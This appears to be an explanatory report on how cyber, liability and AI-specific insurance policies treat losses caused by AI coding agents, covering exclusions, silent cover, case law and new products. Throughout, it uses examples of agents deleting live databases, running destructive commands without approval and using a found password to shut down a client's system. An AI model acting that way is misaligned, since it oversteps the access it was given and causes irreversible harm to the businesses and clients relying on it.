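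Several older limits still apply. The policy covers only the services it describes, so a company insured as a web designer could have trouble claiming for damage its agent did while administering a hospital's database. If the agency promised to pay for lost data even when it was not at fault, a contract exclusion may let the insurer refuse to pay more than the agency would have owed without that promise. Policies normally don't cover intentional wrongdoing, refunds of the agency's fees or the cost of redoing poor work. Insurers also commonly exclude faults that the company knew about before the policy began, so knowingly leaving a client's system unmaintained can put a claim at risk.

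Clients' claims usually have no waiting period, but these policies generally cover only claims made while the policy is in force, for mistakes that happened after a date stated in the policy. If an agent writes faulty code in 2026 and a client sues in 2028, the claim falls under the 2028 policy. An agency that stopped buying cover in 2027 would usually have none for that claim, even though it was insured when the agent wrote the code.

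When both policies might apply, each insurer may prefer the other to pay. Tokio Marine HCC's cyber policy pays only after other available insurance, unless that insurance was expressly written to pay second. If the terms of both policies make them pay second, Tokio Marine HCC pays a share in proportion to its limit. Chubb says many disputes arise because nobody is sure which policy pays first, and advises buyers to have their broker trace at least three AI incidents through all their policies.

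### What insurers told Reuters

*As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), an August Reuters article carried by Claims Journal, reported that insurers including QBE, Beazley and MSIG were reviewing their cyber policies to account for AI agents. Most were clarifying existing wording rather than adding exclusions. The article drew on the views of analysts and eight executives at major companies.

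QBE said that if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident, the cyber policy still covers the resulting losses. Beazley said it was developing new cover as new AI risks emerged. These statements are more helpful to a business whose agent lets in a hacker than to one whose agent uses valid access to delete a database, because the deletion may not count as a conventional cyber incident. Armilla's chief executive told Reuters that the harder cases were those with no conventional attacker and possibly no unauthorised use of credentials.

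Some executives said insurers were discussing targeted exclusions. One would apply when a single AI model or platform causes losses at many organisations at once. Another concerns an agent that acts as designed but makes a costly decision on its own. Some insurers may classify that as a non-cyber event.

That classification could exclude some of the most ordinary coding accidents. In the accident that Wang and colleagues recreated, the agent deleted live records by running a project's tests, and it arguably acted as designed. Yet Tokio Marine HCC's definition of an operational system failure requires only that the outage be unplanned, so an insurer with similar wording would probably have to change that wording before it could reject such a claim.

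The article is a set of interviews, so it cannot show how common these views are. Insurers also have a commercial reason to sound reassuring in public, and none of those quoted described paying or refusing a claim for damage caused by a coding agent.

### Silent cover

None of the definitions above mentions AI. Insurers call this silent cover. The policy neither expressly includes nor expressly excludes losses caused by AI, so whether they are covered depends on its ordinary wording.

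The term comes from an earlier problem called silent cyber. In 2017, the NotPetya malware spread around the world from Ukraine. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under property policies that its insurers had not written as cyber insurance. The insurers invoked an exclusion for acts of war, but a New Jersey appeals court ruled in 2023 that it did not apply. By then, Lloyd's of London had begun requiring its insurers to state whether their property policies covered cyber losses.

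Trout and colleagues say insurers spent years litigating ambiguous terms, mostly in property and other related policies rather than in cyber policies. Insurers still define "cyber event" differently.

Silent AI cover may be harder to resolve. Leung and colleagues point out that AI can be the cause of a loss, the tool someone used, the product that failed or part of the background. The liability of businesses that use AI also falls under different kinds of policy, depending on what they use it for. Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI* concludes that this makes a single endorsement nearly impossible to write.

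Trout and colleagues estimate that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent. This is hard to check because they show no calculation and cite a fact sheet from the insurance broker Aon, three of whose employees co-wrote the report. They list the fact sheet as accessed on 31 December 2025, so it is unclear how it could support a figure for the following March.

The general claim is still plausible, because few businesses have bought insurance that names AI. If insurers had $1 billion of exposure under AI policies and $10 billion under ordinary ones, the silent share would be 10/11, or 91%. But the share could be quite different if measured by policy limits rather than expected losses. Rosanes reports that some people in the industry think such warnings may be overstated, given the commercial interest behind them. Above all, the figure includes exposure under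 policies whose insurers would dispute a claim, so it does not mean that insurers would pay 90% of losses.

If a policy covers unplanned outages and has no exclusion for AI, a policyholder can argue that it covers an outage caused by an AI agent. Two common legal rules support this argument. The insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies, and courts tend to interpret ambiguous wording against the company that wrote it.

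An insurer can reply that a policy's silence about a loss does not mean the loss is covered. The policyholder must first show that the loss fits one of the policy's promises, and a deletion made with valid access is not a security breach. The insurer may also never have charged for the risk. Trout and colleagues add that silent cover makes it harder to see where AI losses are building up and harder for insurers to learn from them, because the claims are scattered across many kinds of policy.

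The policyholder has a stronger argument for payment if the policy broadly covers system failure, and a weaker one if it requires a break-in. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) warns that the uncertainty exposes both sides to disputes. Fenwick reports that some insurers are narrowing their definitions and standard forms at renewal without adding a conspicuous AI exclusion, so a renewed policy may not cover what the old one did.

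Ropes & Gray notes that a company may assume it has no cover and give up a claim that its insurer would have had to pay. A company can also lose a claim by waiting too long. The Tokio Marine HCC policy gives it at most 60 days after discovering a first-party loss to notify the insurer, so a business that spends those days arguing with the vendor of its coding agent, without notifying the insurer, could lose its claim.

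## Which policies now exclude AI, and do the exclusions reach coding agents?

Insurers have written AI exclusions mainly for general liability, directors' liability and errors-and-omissions policies. The best-known are in general liability policies, which seldom covered lost data, so those exclusions change little when a coding agent deletes data. Exclusions in errors-and-omissions policies matter much more, because these policies include technology liability cover, which a client's claim over a coding agent would usually fall under.

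### The three standard endorsements

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts standard wording that most American general liability insurers base their policies on. In January 2026, it introduced three optional endorsements that exclude generative AI. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) printed all three in full.

A general liability policy has two main parts. Coverage A pays claims for bodily injury and property damage. Coverage B pays claims for "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation or copying someone's work in an advertisement.

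| Endorsement | Policy it changes | Claims it removes, if they arise out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Separate cover for products and finished work | Bodily injury and property damage |

All three define generative AI as a "machine-based learning system or model" that is trained on data and can create content or responses, such as text, images, audio, video or code. A coding agent's model clearly fits this definition. Trout and colleagues object that the definition groups agents with simpler systems that return an answer and wait. A developer who accepts one suggested line therefore faces the same exclusion as one who lets an agent run unattended.

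### Why they rarely affect deleted data

The standard general liability form covers physical injury to tangible property and the loss of its use, but it states that "electronic data is not tangible property" (*Section 10.7 Property Damage Liability*). Electronic data includes programs as well as records, so the form treats a deleted app the same way as a deleted database. ISO adopted this rule in 2001. The form also separately excludes damages that result from lost, corrupted or inaccessible data, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Property Damage and the CGL Form* (2011).

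A federal court in Alabama applied both rules in *Camp's Grocery v. State Farm* (2016). Someone had compromised the data on customers' payment cards, and the card issuers wanted the grocer to pay for replacements. Law360's *Drawing a Line Between Tangible Damage and Corrupted Data* (2016) reports that the court found no claim for damage to tangible property, even though the cards were physical objects. The data exclusion would have barred the claim anyway.

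Businesses can buy some of this cover separately. ISO developed a form for electronic data liability, CG 00 65, because the standard policy leaves data out, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Electronic Data Liability Coverage Form* (2015). CG 40 47 changes only the general liability part of a policy, so it should not affect this separate cover.

The table shows what coverage a software contractor would lose if its insurer added CG 40 47. In each case, the contractor's coding agent caused the damage.

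| Damage | Standard general liability policy | With CG 40 47 |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor's own database disappears | No cover, because the policy pays only others' claims | No cover |
| A client's database disappears | No cover, because data is not tangible property | No cover |
| A client's computers will not start | Disputed | No cover |
| Faulty control code burns out a client's motor | Probably covered | No cover |
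| Faulty medical software injures a patient | Probably covered | No cover |

The computers are a disputed case because they are tangible but the fault is in their software. In *Eyeblaster v. Federal Insurance* (2010), a US appeals court treated a frozen computer as tangible property that its owner could not use, although the policy did not count data as tangible. An insurer that uses the standard form could still invoke the exclusion for inaccessible data.

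CG 40 47 therefore matters most to companies whose software controls physical things, such as medical devices, vehicles and factory machines. Technology liability policies usually exclude bodily injury and physical damage because general liability policies cover them, so a company that writes control software with a coding agent could lose its only cover for an injury. A web agency would lose much less because, even under Coverage B, the standard form already gives little cover to businesses that design websites for others.

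### Exclusions in errors-and-omissions and directors' policies

The insurer W. R. Berkley introduced a much broader exclusion in 2025, which it calls "absolute". Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that Berkley wrote it for directors' and officers' policies, errors-and-omissions policies and fiduciary policies (which cover people who manage benefit plans).

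Berkley's definition of AI covers much more than generative systems. Jones Day's *A-Eye” on Coverage* quotes it as including any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, which could include a spam filter. Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article from an association of insurance agents, reports that the exclusion also applies to actual or alleged use of AI "by any person or entity", so the policyholder need not have used AI itself.

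The web agency that owed a retailer $180,000 for a deleted product database would probably receive nothing from its insurer, instead of $155,000, if its technology liability policy had this exclusion. The agency could not avoid the exclusion by blaming poor supervision, because the exclusion also applies to a company's policies on AI and its breaches of legal duties in using AI.

Directors could lose cover too. If a coding agent caused a long outage and the company's share price fell, investors might sue the directors for exaggerating the company's controls on AI. Berkley's wording would probably exclude that claim.

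The word "alleged" also broadens the exclusion. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from a Washington think tank, points out that a claimant need only assert that AI was involved for the insurer to invoke the exclusion. A client that knew nothing about how a contractor worked could add one speculative sentence about AI to its complaint and jeopardize the insurance that would have paid its claim.

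Some other insurers exclude claims "based upon, arising out of, or in any way involving" generative AI, according to *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026). This exclusion is narrower because it applies only to use by the insured, but the phrase "in any way involving" makes it broader, since it arguably doesn't require the AI to have caused anything.

Many large insurers have sought permission to use AI exclusions. Trout and colleagues name Cincinnati Financial, Philadelphia Insurance and Berkley, and CSIS adds Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG, among others. The insurers' forms differ, so a business has to read its own policy to know what is excluded.

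Cyber policies have changed less. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are creeping into insurance* reports that broad exclusions have appeared in directors', errors-and-omissions, employment, fiduciary and crime policies, but have not yet become a problem in cyber policies. Fenwick likewise calls cyber policies the most stable source of cover for AI risks. But Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP sells evidence about AI risk to underwriters, found exclusionary wording spreading faster than new AI cover in several kinds of policy, including cyber (reported in Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*).

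Insurers have a commercial reason not to impose an absolute AI exclusion on software firms that write most of their code with agents, because it would make those firms' technology liability policies almost worthless. The exclusion may be a greater danger to businesses that don't think of themselves as software companies, such as an engineering consultancy whose staff use a coding agent to build a calculation tool for a client.

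### How courts read "arising out of"

Most American courts read "arising out of" broadly, so an exclusion can apply even if AI was not the main or most recent cause of a loss. In many states, some causal connection is enough. A useful test is whether the claim would still exist without the AI.

New York's highest court used a test of this kind in *Mount Vernon v. Creative Housing* (1996). A woman who had been assaulted in an apartment building sued the owner for failing to keep the building safe. The owner's policy excluded claims based on assault. The owner argued that the claim was about its own negligence, but the court applied the exclusion because there would have been no claim without the assault. An insurer could use the same reasoning to apply an AI exclusion to a claim that a company carelessly supervised its coding agent.

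California's Supreme Court was more generous to the policyholder in *State Farm v. Partridge* (1973). A man had filed down his pistol's trigger mechanism so that it fired too easily. While he was driving over rough ground with the pistol in his hand, it went off and injured a passenger. His home insurance excluded injuries arising out of the use of a vehicle, but the court held that the policy still covered him because modifying the pistol was careless in itself and had nothing to do with driving. A company might therefore be covered despite an AI exclusion if a separate human mistake helped cause the loss.

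Policyholders can also rely on the rule that courts read exclusions narrowly. Jones Day calls the phrase "arising out of" vague and advises businesses to have it removed from AI exclusions. But the phrase is common in insurance, and many courts have found its meaning clear, so a business can't count on winning by arguing that it is vague.

### Three tests with a coding agent

The table shows how the wordings apply to three kinds of accident, with two versions of the accident involving an old library. It includes only losses that the policy would otherwise cover, so for the ISO wording the accident must have injured someone or damaged something physical.

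| Accident | ISO wording | "In any way involving" the insured's use | Berkley wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent writes faulty code and a developer approves it | Probably excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Agent updates an old library but the fault was already there | Probably covered | Disputed | Probably covered, unless AI helped write the library |
| Agent's update introduces a fault that a person wrote | Disputed, but probably excluded | Excluded | Probably excluded |
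| Agent runs a destructive command alone | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

The exclusion probably still applies when a developer approved the agent's code. The policyholder could argue that the developer's careless review caused the loss. But the review did harm only because the agent had written faulty code, just as the building owner's negligence in the New York case mattered only because of the assault. The California case would not help the policyholder much, because the review was not independent of the AI.

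The insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies, so the policyholder's best defence may be a lack of evidence. After months of editing by people and agents, it may be impossible to show who wrote the faulty line. Detailed records of an agent's work make accidents easier to investigate, but they could also give the insurer the proof it needs to reject a claim, which gives policyholders a reason not to keep them.

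In the library example, the outcome depends on what the update changed. Suppose a person wrote a faulty function in 2015. If the customer's software already used it and the agent installed a newer version with the same fault, the loss would have happened anyway, so it probably does not arise out of AI. But if the customer's old version was sound and the agent installed a faulty one, the insurer can argue that the loss would not have happened without the agent. The customer could reply that the agent changed only a version number and that a person made the mistake.

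Many companies update libraries with simple programs that follow fixed rules. If one of these programs installed the same faulty version, the ISO exclusion would not apply, because the program is not a trained model. The insurer's payment could therefore depend on which tool changed the version number, even if the damage and the mistake in the code were identical.

Berkley's wording could also apply to a company that never uses AI. If a volunteer used a coding agent to write a faulty library and the company installed it by hand, any resulting loss could arise out of AI use by "any person". The company might have no way to learn that the volunteer had used AI before an accident happened.

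An insurer has the clearest case for applying an AI exclusion when an agent acts alone. If the agent finds a password and shuts down a client's system, the claim would not exist without AI. The customer could point to its own mistake in leaving the password within the agent's reach, but that mistake caused harm only because of what the agent did.

No court appears to have ruled on how these exclusions apply. In July 2026, Alana McMullin, an insurance disputes lawyer at Lathrop GPM, told Insurance Journal that there had been no leading case. She expected the first disputes to involve errors-and-omissions and directors' policies. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) also describes disputes over these exclusions as still to come.

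### What regulators have approved

In most American states, insurers must file new policy wording with the state regulator. Trout and colleagues say regulators have approved over 80% of AI exclusion forms. CSIS traces the same figure to an April 23, 2026 report by The Information, a technology news site. That report covered requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*.

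Insuraviews, which tracks insurers' filings, got very different figures when it analyzed over 40,000 forms of all kinds filed between January 1 and April 21, 2026. It found that regulators had approved just over 41% of generative AI exclusions and rejected fewer than 1%, according to Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*. The remaining filings were probably still pending, or came from states where insurers can use a form without waiting for approval. If regulators approved 41 filings for every one they rejected, they approved about 98% of those they decided. Both counts suggest that regulators rarely reject these exclusions. Their reasons for doing so included excessive breadth, missing definitions and conflicts with state AI laws.

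These figures also miss surplus lines insurers, which specialise in unusual risks and generally don't need state approval for their wording. These insurers write many cyber and technology liability policies, so one could exclude coding agents from such a policy without being counted.

### How many businesses have lost cover

Nobody has published the share of policies that contain an AI exclusion. The most detailed count comes from Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors. Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* reports that the company found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to July 31, 2026, and that 2,369 of them were in force. The count was zero in mid-2025.

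The 2,369 records can include the same insurer many times, because the review covered 49 states and the District of Columbia, and a single form used in all of them could produce 50 records. At that rate, 47 forms would account for 2,350 records. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. Insuraviews reports that seven insurers made over 60% of the filings.

"In force" means only that insurers may use the form. They often file wording so that they can use it later, and then apply it to selected customers. AIG obtained permission to use an exclusion but said it had no current plans to do so. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO endorsements at Verisk, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers had adopted them.

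The broker Gallagher reports in *What construction companies should know* that the ISO exclusion CG 40 47 is beginning to appear on general liability policies. Kenneally says most companies that lost AI cover did so without knowing it, but doesn't say how many lost it. The co-founder of Testudo, which sells AI cover, predicted in 2025 that 95% of insurers would use the ISO exclusions immediately. That prediction looks like a sales pitch, given AIG's decision and Lam's uncertainty. Darryl Smith of the law firm Clyde & Co expects the 2026 renewals to give the first real indication of adoption, according to *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*.

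Businesses should check their umbrella and excess policies for AI exclusions, as well as their main policies. Umbrella and excess policies pay when a claim exceeds the limit of the policy beneath them, and about 40% of the generative AI exclusions that insurers have filed are for these policies. Suppose a company has a $1 million general liability policy without an AI exclusion and a $5 million umbrella policy with one. If its coding agent's faulty code injures someone and the claim is $3 million, the general liability policy pays $1 million and the company pays the other $2 million.

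Some British insurers are adding wording that expressly covers AI, while American insurers still focus on exclusions, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

### Are the exclusions justified?

Insurers defend the exclusions mainly by arguing that they never charged for AI risks. According to CSIS, the reinsurance broker Lockton Re said in February 2026 that general liability insurers did not model, underwrite or price these risks. Lam argues that without exclusions, some underwriters might refuse to insure a business entirely. A company that uses agents for a small part of its work may prefer a policy that excludes AI to having no policy.

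Insurers also fear that one mistake could produce thousands of claims. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated AI camera that approves an entire run of defective products before anyone notices. A popular coding agent could put the same fault into many companies' software. That is a good reason to exclude or limit losses from one failure that affects many customers at once, but a much weaker reason to exclude losses when one agency deletes one client's database.

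Trout and colleagues favour a targeted exclusion for failures of the underlying AI model. They admit that it would be hard to apply, because without good logs it is often impossible to tell whether the model or the customer's configuration caused a loss. For coding agents, this could turn many claims into the familiar dispute between vendor and customer over the cause, with the insurer blaming the model to avoid paying.

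AI lawsuits rose 978% between 2021 and 2025. Insurers often cite this growth, but it is weak evidence about coding agents because, according to McMullin, most AI lawsuits have concerned intellectual property, privacy, discrimination, consumer protection and securities.

Brokers and policyholders' lawyers object most strongly to the breadth of the exclusions. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, said in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty", and added that there had been very few claims so far (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). His colleague Nick Studer argued that it would be impossible to separate AI from the other causes of a loss. Marsh earns money by arranging insurance, so it benefits when policies are attractive to buyers. But the library example supports Studer's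 point, since a tiny change by an agent could determine whether an old human mistake is insured.

A business may not know which of its tools count as AI. *The Hidden C-Suite Risk Of AI Failures*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, raises the question of whether the insurer would know either. Jones Day suggests negotiating clear definitions and an exception for incidental use of AI. That exception could help a shop that occasionally asks a chatbot for advice, but would do little for a software company that uses coding agents every day.

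A more useful compromise would cover AI tools that a company has disclosed to its insurer and can audit. Insuraviews expects insurers to start offering such exceptions. For a coding agent, the insurer could cover changes that a named person approved and exclude commands that the agent ran on live systems without approval. Both sides could check the logs to see which rule applied, which would give the company a reason to keep them.

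## What do AI-specific policies promise to pay?

AI-specific policies mainly promise to pay claims that clients and other outsiders bring against a business. Few clearly promise to cover the business's own lost data and income, which are the typical losses when a coding agent goes wrong. Sellers advertise limits of up to $50 million, but they publish little of their policy wording and almost nothing about the claims they have paid.

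Insurers call a policy that explicitly covers AI losses "affirmative cover". It comes as a performance guarantee, a separate liability policy or an endorsement to an ordinary policy. Many of the sellers are start-ups that do not carry the risk themselves. Armilla, Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) are managing general agents, which assess customers and sell policies on behalf of insurers. Leung and colleagues found that such firms and the reinsurer Munich Re dominate the market. A buyer therefore needs to know which insurer carries the risk, as well as who sold the policy.

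### Performance guarantees

In this design, a vendor promises its customers that its AI will meet a measurable standard. If the AI falls short, the vendor pays the customer an agreed sum and the insurer reimburses the vendor. Munich Re has sold this cover since 2018 under the name aiSure.

Barker, a Munich Re client, uses AI to value luxury goods that borrowers offer as security for loans. If a valuation is wrong, Barker pays the lender the difference, and Barker's Munich Re policy covers what it owes. For example, if Barker valued a watch at $10,000 and it sold for $8,000, the lender might receive $2,000.

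The insurer Mosaic began offering a version for AI developers and vendors in February 2026, with up to 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars of cover, according to *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers* (Mixides, 2026). It pays out when a model misses an accuracy target, not when there is a cyberattack or an outage. Mosaic's head of AI underwriting told The Royal Gazette that the target differs for each risk, depending on the model and what the vendor has guaranteed.

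A target based on averages fits coding agents badly. Suppose a vendor guarantees that its agent will complete a share g of N tasks, and agrees to pay p for each task by which it falls short. If the agent's actual success rate is a and the policy limit is C, the insurer pays

min(p × N × max(g − a, 0), C)

If the guaranteed success rate is 95% and the agent completes 92% of 1,000 tasks, it falls 30 tasks short. At $200 per task, the payment is $6,000. But if the agent completes 999 tasks and deletes the live database in the last one, its success rate is 99.9%, so the insurer pays nothing. Munich Re describes the cover as suited to frequent, small losses.

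A vendor could avoid this problem by guaranteeing a particular safeguard. For example, it could promise that the agent will never run a command the customer has blocked, and agree to pay for restoring the data if it does. A single failure would then trigger the guarantee. Armilla sells insurance that could back such a promise. Armilla's *AI Insurance* says the product funds the customer's remedy when an agent misses an objective set in the contract. But the customer gets only the remedy the vendor agreed to, which may be just a refund of fees.

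The guarantee also leaves outages, data breaches and negligent deployment to cyber and technology liability policies, according to Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re*. An insurer could treat giving an agent the password to a live database as negligent deployment.

Some policies cover the business that uses the AI. Munich Re lists "own damages/financial losses" among the risks that aiSure can cover, and says losses can include the cost of business interruption. Munich Re's *Insure the performance of your Artificial Intelligence solutions* describes a related product, aiSelf, for companies that use AI in their own operations, including AI they have bought. A shop could in principle insure its own losses this way, but it would need to agree with the insurer on a measure of performance that a single deletion would breach.

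Trout and colleagues expect performance guarantees to become a smaller part of the market as broader cover grows.

### Separate liability policies

Armilla's policy has the clearest public description. It covers third-party claims over AI errors, harmful outputs, mistakes by agents, data leaks without a break-in and damage to others' property, as well as some regulatory investigations and fines. Companies that build or use AI can buy it. According to Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance*, the policy pays up to $25 million for all claims against one company and up to $5 million for each model.

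The second limit could matter more to a software business. If a web agency uses a single model for all its clients, it may have at most $5 million of cover, however large its overall limit. That depends on whether the policy defines a "model" as the underlying model or as each system built on it.

In January 2026, Armilla (2026) described the policy as "all risks" and listed improper tool use among the agent failures it covers. That description would fit a coding agent that deletes a client's database. But Armilla's own example of an agent claim is narrower. In it, a procurement agent falls below a measure of accuracy specified in the policy and sends clients' orders to the wrong suppliers. *Lloyd’s insurers launch first AI chatbot error policies*, an early account in The Decoder, reported a similar condition, that the policy would have covered Air Canada's chatbot mistake if the chatbot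 had performed significantly below expectations.

A buyer should therefore ask whether one catastrophic command is enough for a claim, or whether the agent's average performance must also have fallen. If the policy requires that fall, an agency could have a valid complaint from a client and still be unable to claim.

Testudo also sells its policy through the Lloyd's market, where many insurers share unusual risks. It began issuing policies in January 2026 and targets medium-sized businesses that face claims over generative AI. Big “I” describes the policy as claims-made, meaning it covers only claims made while it is in force, as most technology liability policies do. The only available figure for its limit is $9.25 million, which needs confirmation because it comes from AgentInsured, an anonymous website.

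AIUC combines liability insurance with a certificate. It tests agents against its own standard, AIUC-1, and offers cover to vendors and their customers, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. The company claims its policies cover up to $50 million in losses (Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*). In February 2026, ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, announced it was the first company with a live policy of this kind. The policy covers voice agents.

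It is unclear what the AIUC policy gives a customer directly. Goldman (2025) writes in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* that the policies cover customers and vendors when an agent causes harm. If a policy covers only the vendor's liability, the customer can get no more than the vendor legally owes, which the contract may cap at a year's fees. A customer would be much better off if the policy named it as an insured and covered its own losses, or if the vendor raised its liability cap to match the insurance.

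### Endorsements to ordinary policies

An endorsement lets the business avoid buying a second policy, but the existing policy's retention and limit normally still apply. The endorsement can also help with the customer's own losses, because most cyber policies already cover some of them.

The insurer Coalition added an AI endorsement to its cyber policies in 2024 and has included it in its base policy since 2025. The original version treated a security failure caused by AI as a security failure under the policy. That helps a business if an attacker uses AI to break in, but probably not if its own agent deletes records by mistake.

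Coalition announced another endorsement in December 2025, but it is for deepfakes (fake recordings or images of real people) and has little to do with coding agents. It is available in eight countries, including the UK and the US, according to IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*.

In October 2024, AXA XL launched an endorsement for businesses that develop their own generative AI. It adds cover for poisoned training data, infringement of usage rights and breaches of AI regulation. CFC and Tokio Marine Kiln have extended policies that pay for defending intellectual property claims. These could help a company accused of copying code, although the vendor of its coding agent may already have promised to defend it. Neither is aimed at deletions or outages.

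The table compares the three designs.

| | Performance guarantee | Separate liability policy | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | aiSure | Armilla, Testudo, AIUC | Coalition, AXA XL, CFC |
| Trigger | The AI misses an agreed target | An outsider claims for harm caused by AI | An event the endorsement names, such as a security failure caused by AI |
| Who holds the policy | Usually the vendor | Vendors and businesses that use AI | Whoever holds the main policy |
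| Customer's own data and income | Only in versions for businesses that use AI | Not under Armilla; unclear under AIUC | Only if the event meets the trigger and the main policy covers the loss |
| Highest advertised limit | 15 million euros or dollars, through Mosaic | $50 million, from AIUC | Usually set by the main policy |
| Main gaps | Outages, breaches, negligent deployment | The policyholder's own losses | Accidents outside the named events |
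| On sale since | 2018 | 2025 (Armilla, AIUC) and 2026 (Testudo) | 2024 (Coalition, AXA XL) |

### How Chaucer and Armilla separate the losses

In February 2026, Armilla and the Lloyd's insurer Chaucer launched Vanguard AI, which combines Chaucer's cyber and technology liability policy with Armilla's AI liability policy. According to Armilla (2026), Chaucer's policy still pays first for breaches, business interruption and failures of technology services. Armilla's policy covers losses from wrong outputs, poor performance and AI agents' actions "where no cyber event has occurred".

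Chaucer's part has a limit of $10 million, and Armilla's has a separate limit of $25 million or more. A business with an $8 million AI claim in March would still have Chaucer's full $10 million for a ransomware attack in June. If a single $10 million policy covered both, the first claim could leave only $2 million for the second.

When an incident involves both kinds of failure, the companies divide the claim according to the harm, using rules agreed in advance. The announcement does not give the rules, but its general description suggests how some accidents at a web agency would be treated.

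| What happens | Which policy would probably respond |
|---|---|
| A criminal hijacks the agent and steals a client's records | Chaucer's cyber cover |
| The agent recommends the wrong product and a client claims its losses | Armilla's policy |
| The agent takes the agency's own website offline | Chaucer's business interruption cover, if it includes accidents |
| The agent deletes a client's database and the client claims | Either, depending on the allocation rules |
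| The agent deletes the agency's own files but nothing goes offline | Chaucer's, if it covers data lost by accident; otherwise neither |

The client's deleted database is the hardest case to classify. An agent's action caused the loss, which suggests that Armilla's policy applies, but the loss is also a failure of a technology service, which suggests Chaucer's. The arrangement should still reduce disputes, because the business has both policies and Chaucer is also one of the insurers behind Armilla. Two unrelated insurers could each avoid the whole payment by arguing that the other's policy covers the loss.

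The structure does less for the agency's own files, because Armilla pays only claims by others.

### The wording

The full text of AI policies is hard to find publicly, so a buyer usually has to ask for it. A policy's definition of AI can change what the insurer owes.

*AI and Policy Wordings* (2026), a presentation by the law firm DAC Beachcroft to the Lloyd's market, includes a sample definition of AI that begins with "any machine-based system" and compares several others. One from a British legal taskforce describes AI as "a technology that is autonomous". An insurer could argue that a coding agent isn't autonomous if a developer approves each command. Another defines generative AI as an algorithm that produces content, such as text, images, audio and video. That definition could leave room to argue that a command to delete a database isn't content.

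Policyholders want a narrow definition of AI in an exclusion and a broad one in an AI policy. If a business buys an AI policy to fill the gap left by an AI exclusion in its technology liability policy, the two policies should use the same definition. Otherwise, a loss could be AI-related under the exclusion but not under the AI policy, so neither would cover it.

The policy should also state who decides whether AI caused a loss. Armilla's *Your AI product passed technical due diligence* suggests that buyers ask whether the policy defines this or lets the insurer decide after a claim. Armilla has an interest in making rival policies look vague, but the question is also worth asking about its own policy.

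### Cover sold for coding agents

A few sellers have approached the makers of coding agents. VentureBeat reported in 2025 that AIUC was working with Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. The start-up Klaimee lists software development among the AI agent uses it covers and promises a decision within 24 hours.

Lovable, which lets people build apps by describing them, announced in July 2026 that it was the first coding agent platform to earn AIUC-1 certification. The Next Web's *Lovable’s answer to enterprise AI risk is an insurance policy from Lloyd’s* states that customers who use a certified agent have insurance through Lloyd's against the failures the standard aims to prevent. Lovable's (2026) announcement mentions testing and certification but not insurance.

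The difference matters because a certificate pays nothing. The Next Web does not report the policy's limit, retention or wording, so a Lovable customer should not rely on this cover without a document that names the customer as an insured or a contract in which Lovable promises to pay. The customer should also check whether the insurance covers damage done while the agent is building an app, faults in the finished app, or both.

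Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that launched in October 2026, offers insurance for when an AI agent "fails or causes a loss", according to Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026). Its software finds the AI agents a company runs, measures the risk of each and blocks decisions that break the company's rules, and the insurance covers the risk that remains. The software measures an agent's risk again whenever the model, tools or data change.

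This could suit coding agents well, because blocking a deletion is better than paying for one. An ordinary insurer assesses a company once a year, while a coding agent's vendor might change its model several times in that time. But blocking only helps if the agent's commands go through Harbor's software and the company has written the right rule.

The insurance is harder to assess. The phrase "causes a loss" could include the customer's own data and income, but Insurance Journal reports no limit, insurer or detailed terms. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) says Harbor will back the remaining risk with its own money. Harbor has raised $10 million, so five losses of $2 million would use it all, even if the company spent nothing on staff or software. Large customers will want a well-funded insurer behind the promise.

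### Cover for the customer's own loss

PocketOS and its host spent days dealing with a deletion. A business in that position needs a policy that pays for restoring data and for income lost during the disruption. Armilla's liability policy does not cover these losses, and Coalition's AI endorsement may not, because the deletion involved no attacker.

One possible exception is an endorsement from Counterpart, a Los Angeles insurance start-up. AI CERTs, a company that sells AI training, reports that the endorsement covers both first-party and third-party harm from AI agents. Counterpart added it to policies for professionals and health-care businesses, so a software company may not be able to buy it. It is also unclear which first-party losses are covered. Coverage for hiring a consultant to investigate an accident would count as first-party, but it is worth much less than coverage for a month's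 lost income.

Google Cloud customers can buy another kind of cover from insurers that work with Google. It can include income lost because Google's services failed, according to The National Law Review. Like dependent business interruption cover, it insures customers against their supplier's mistakes but not their own.

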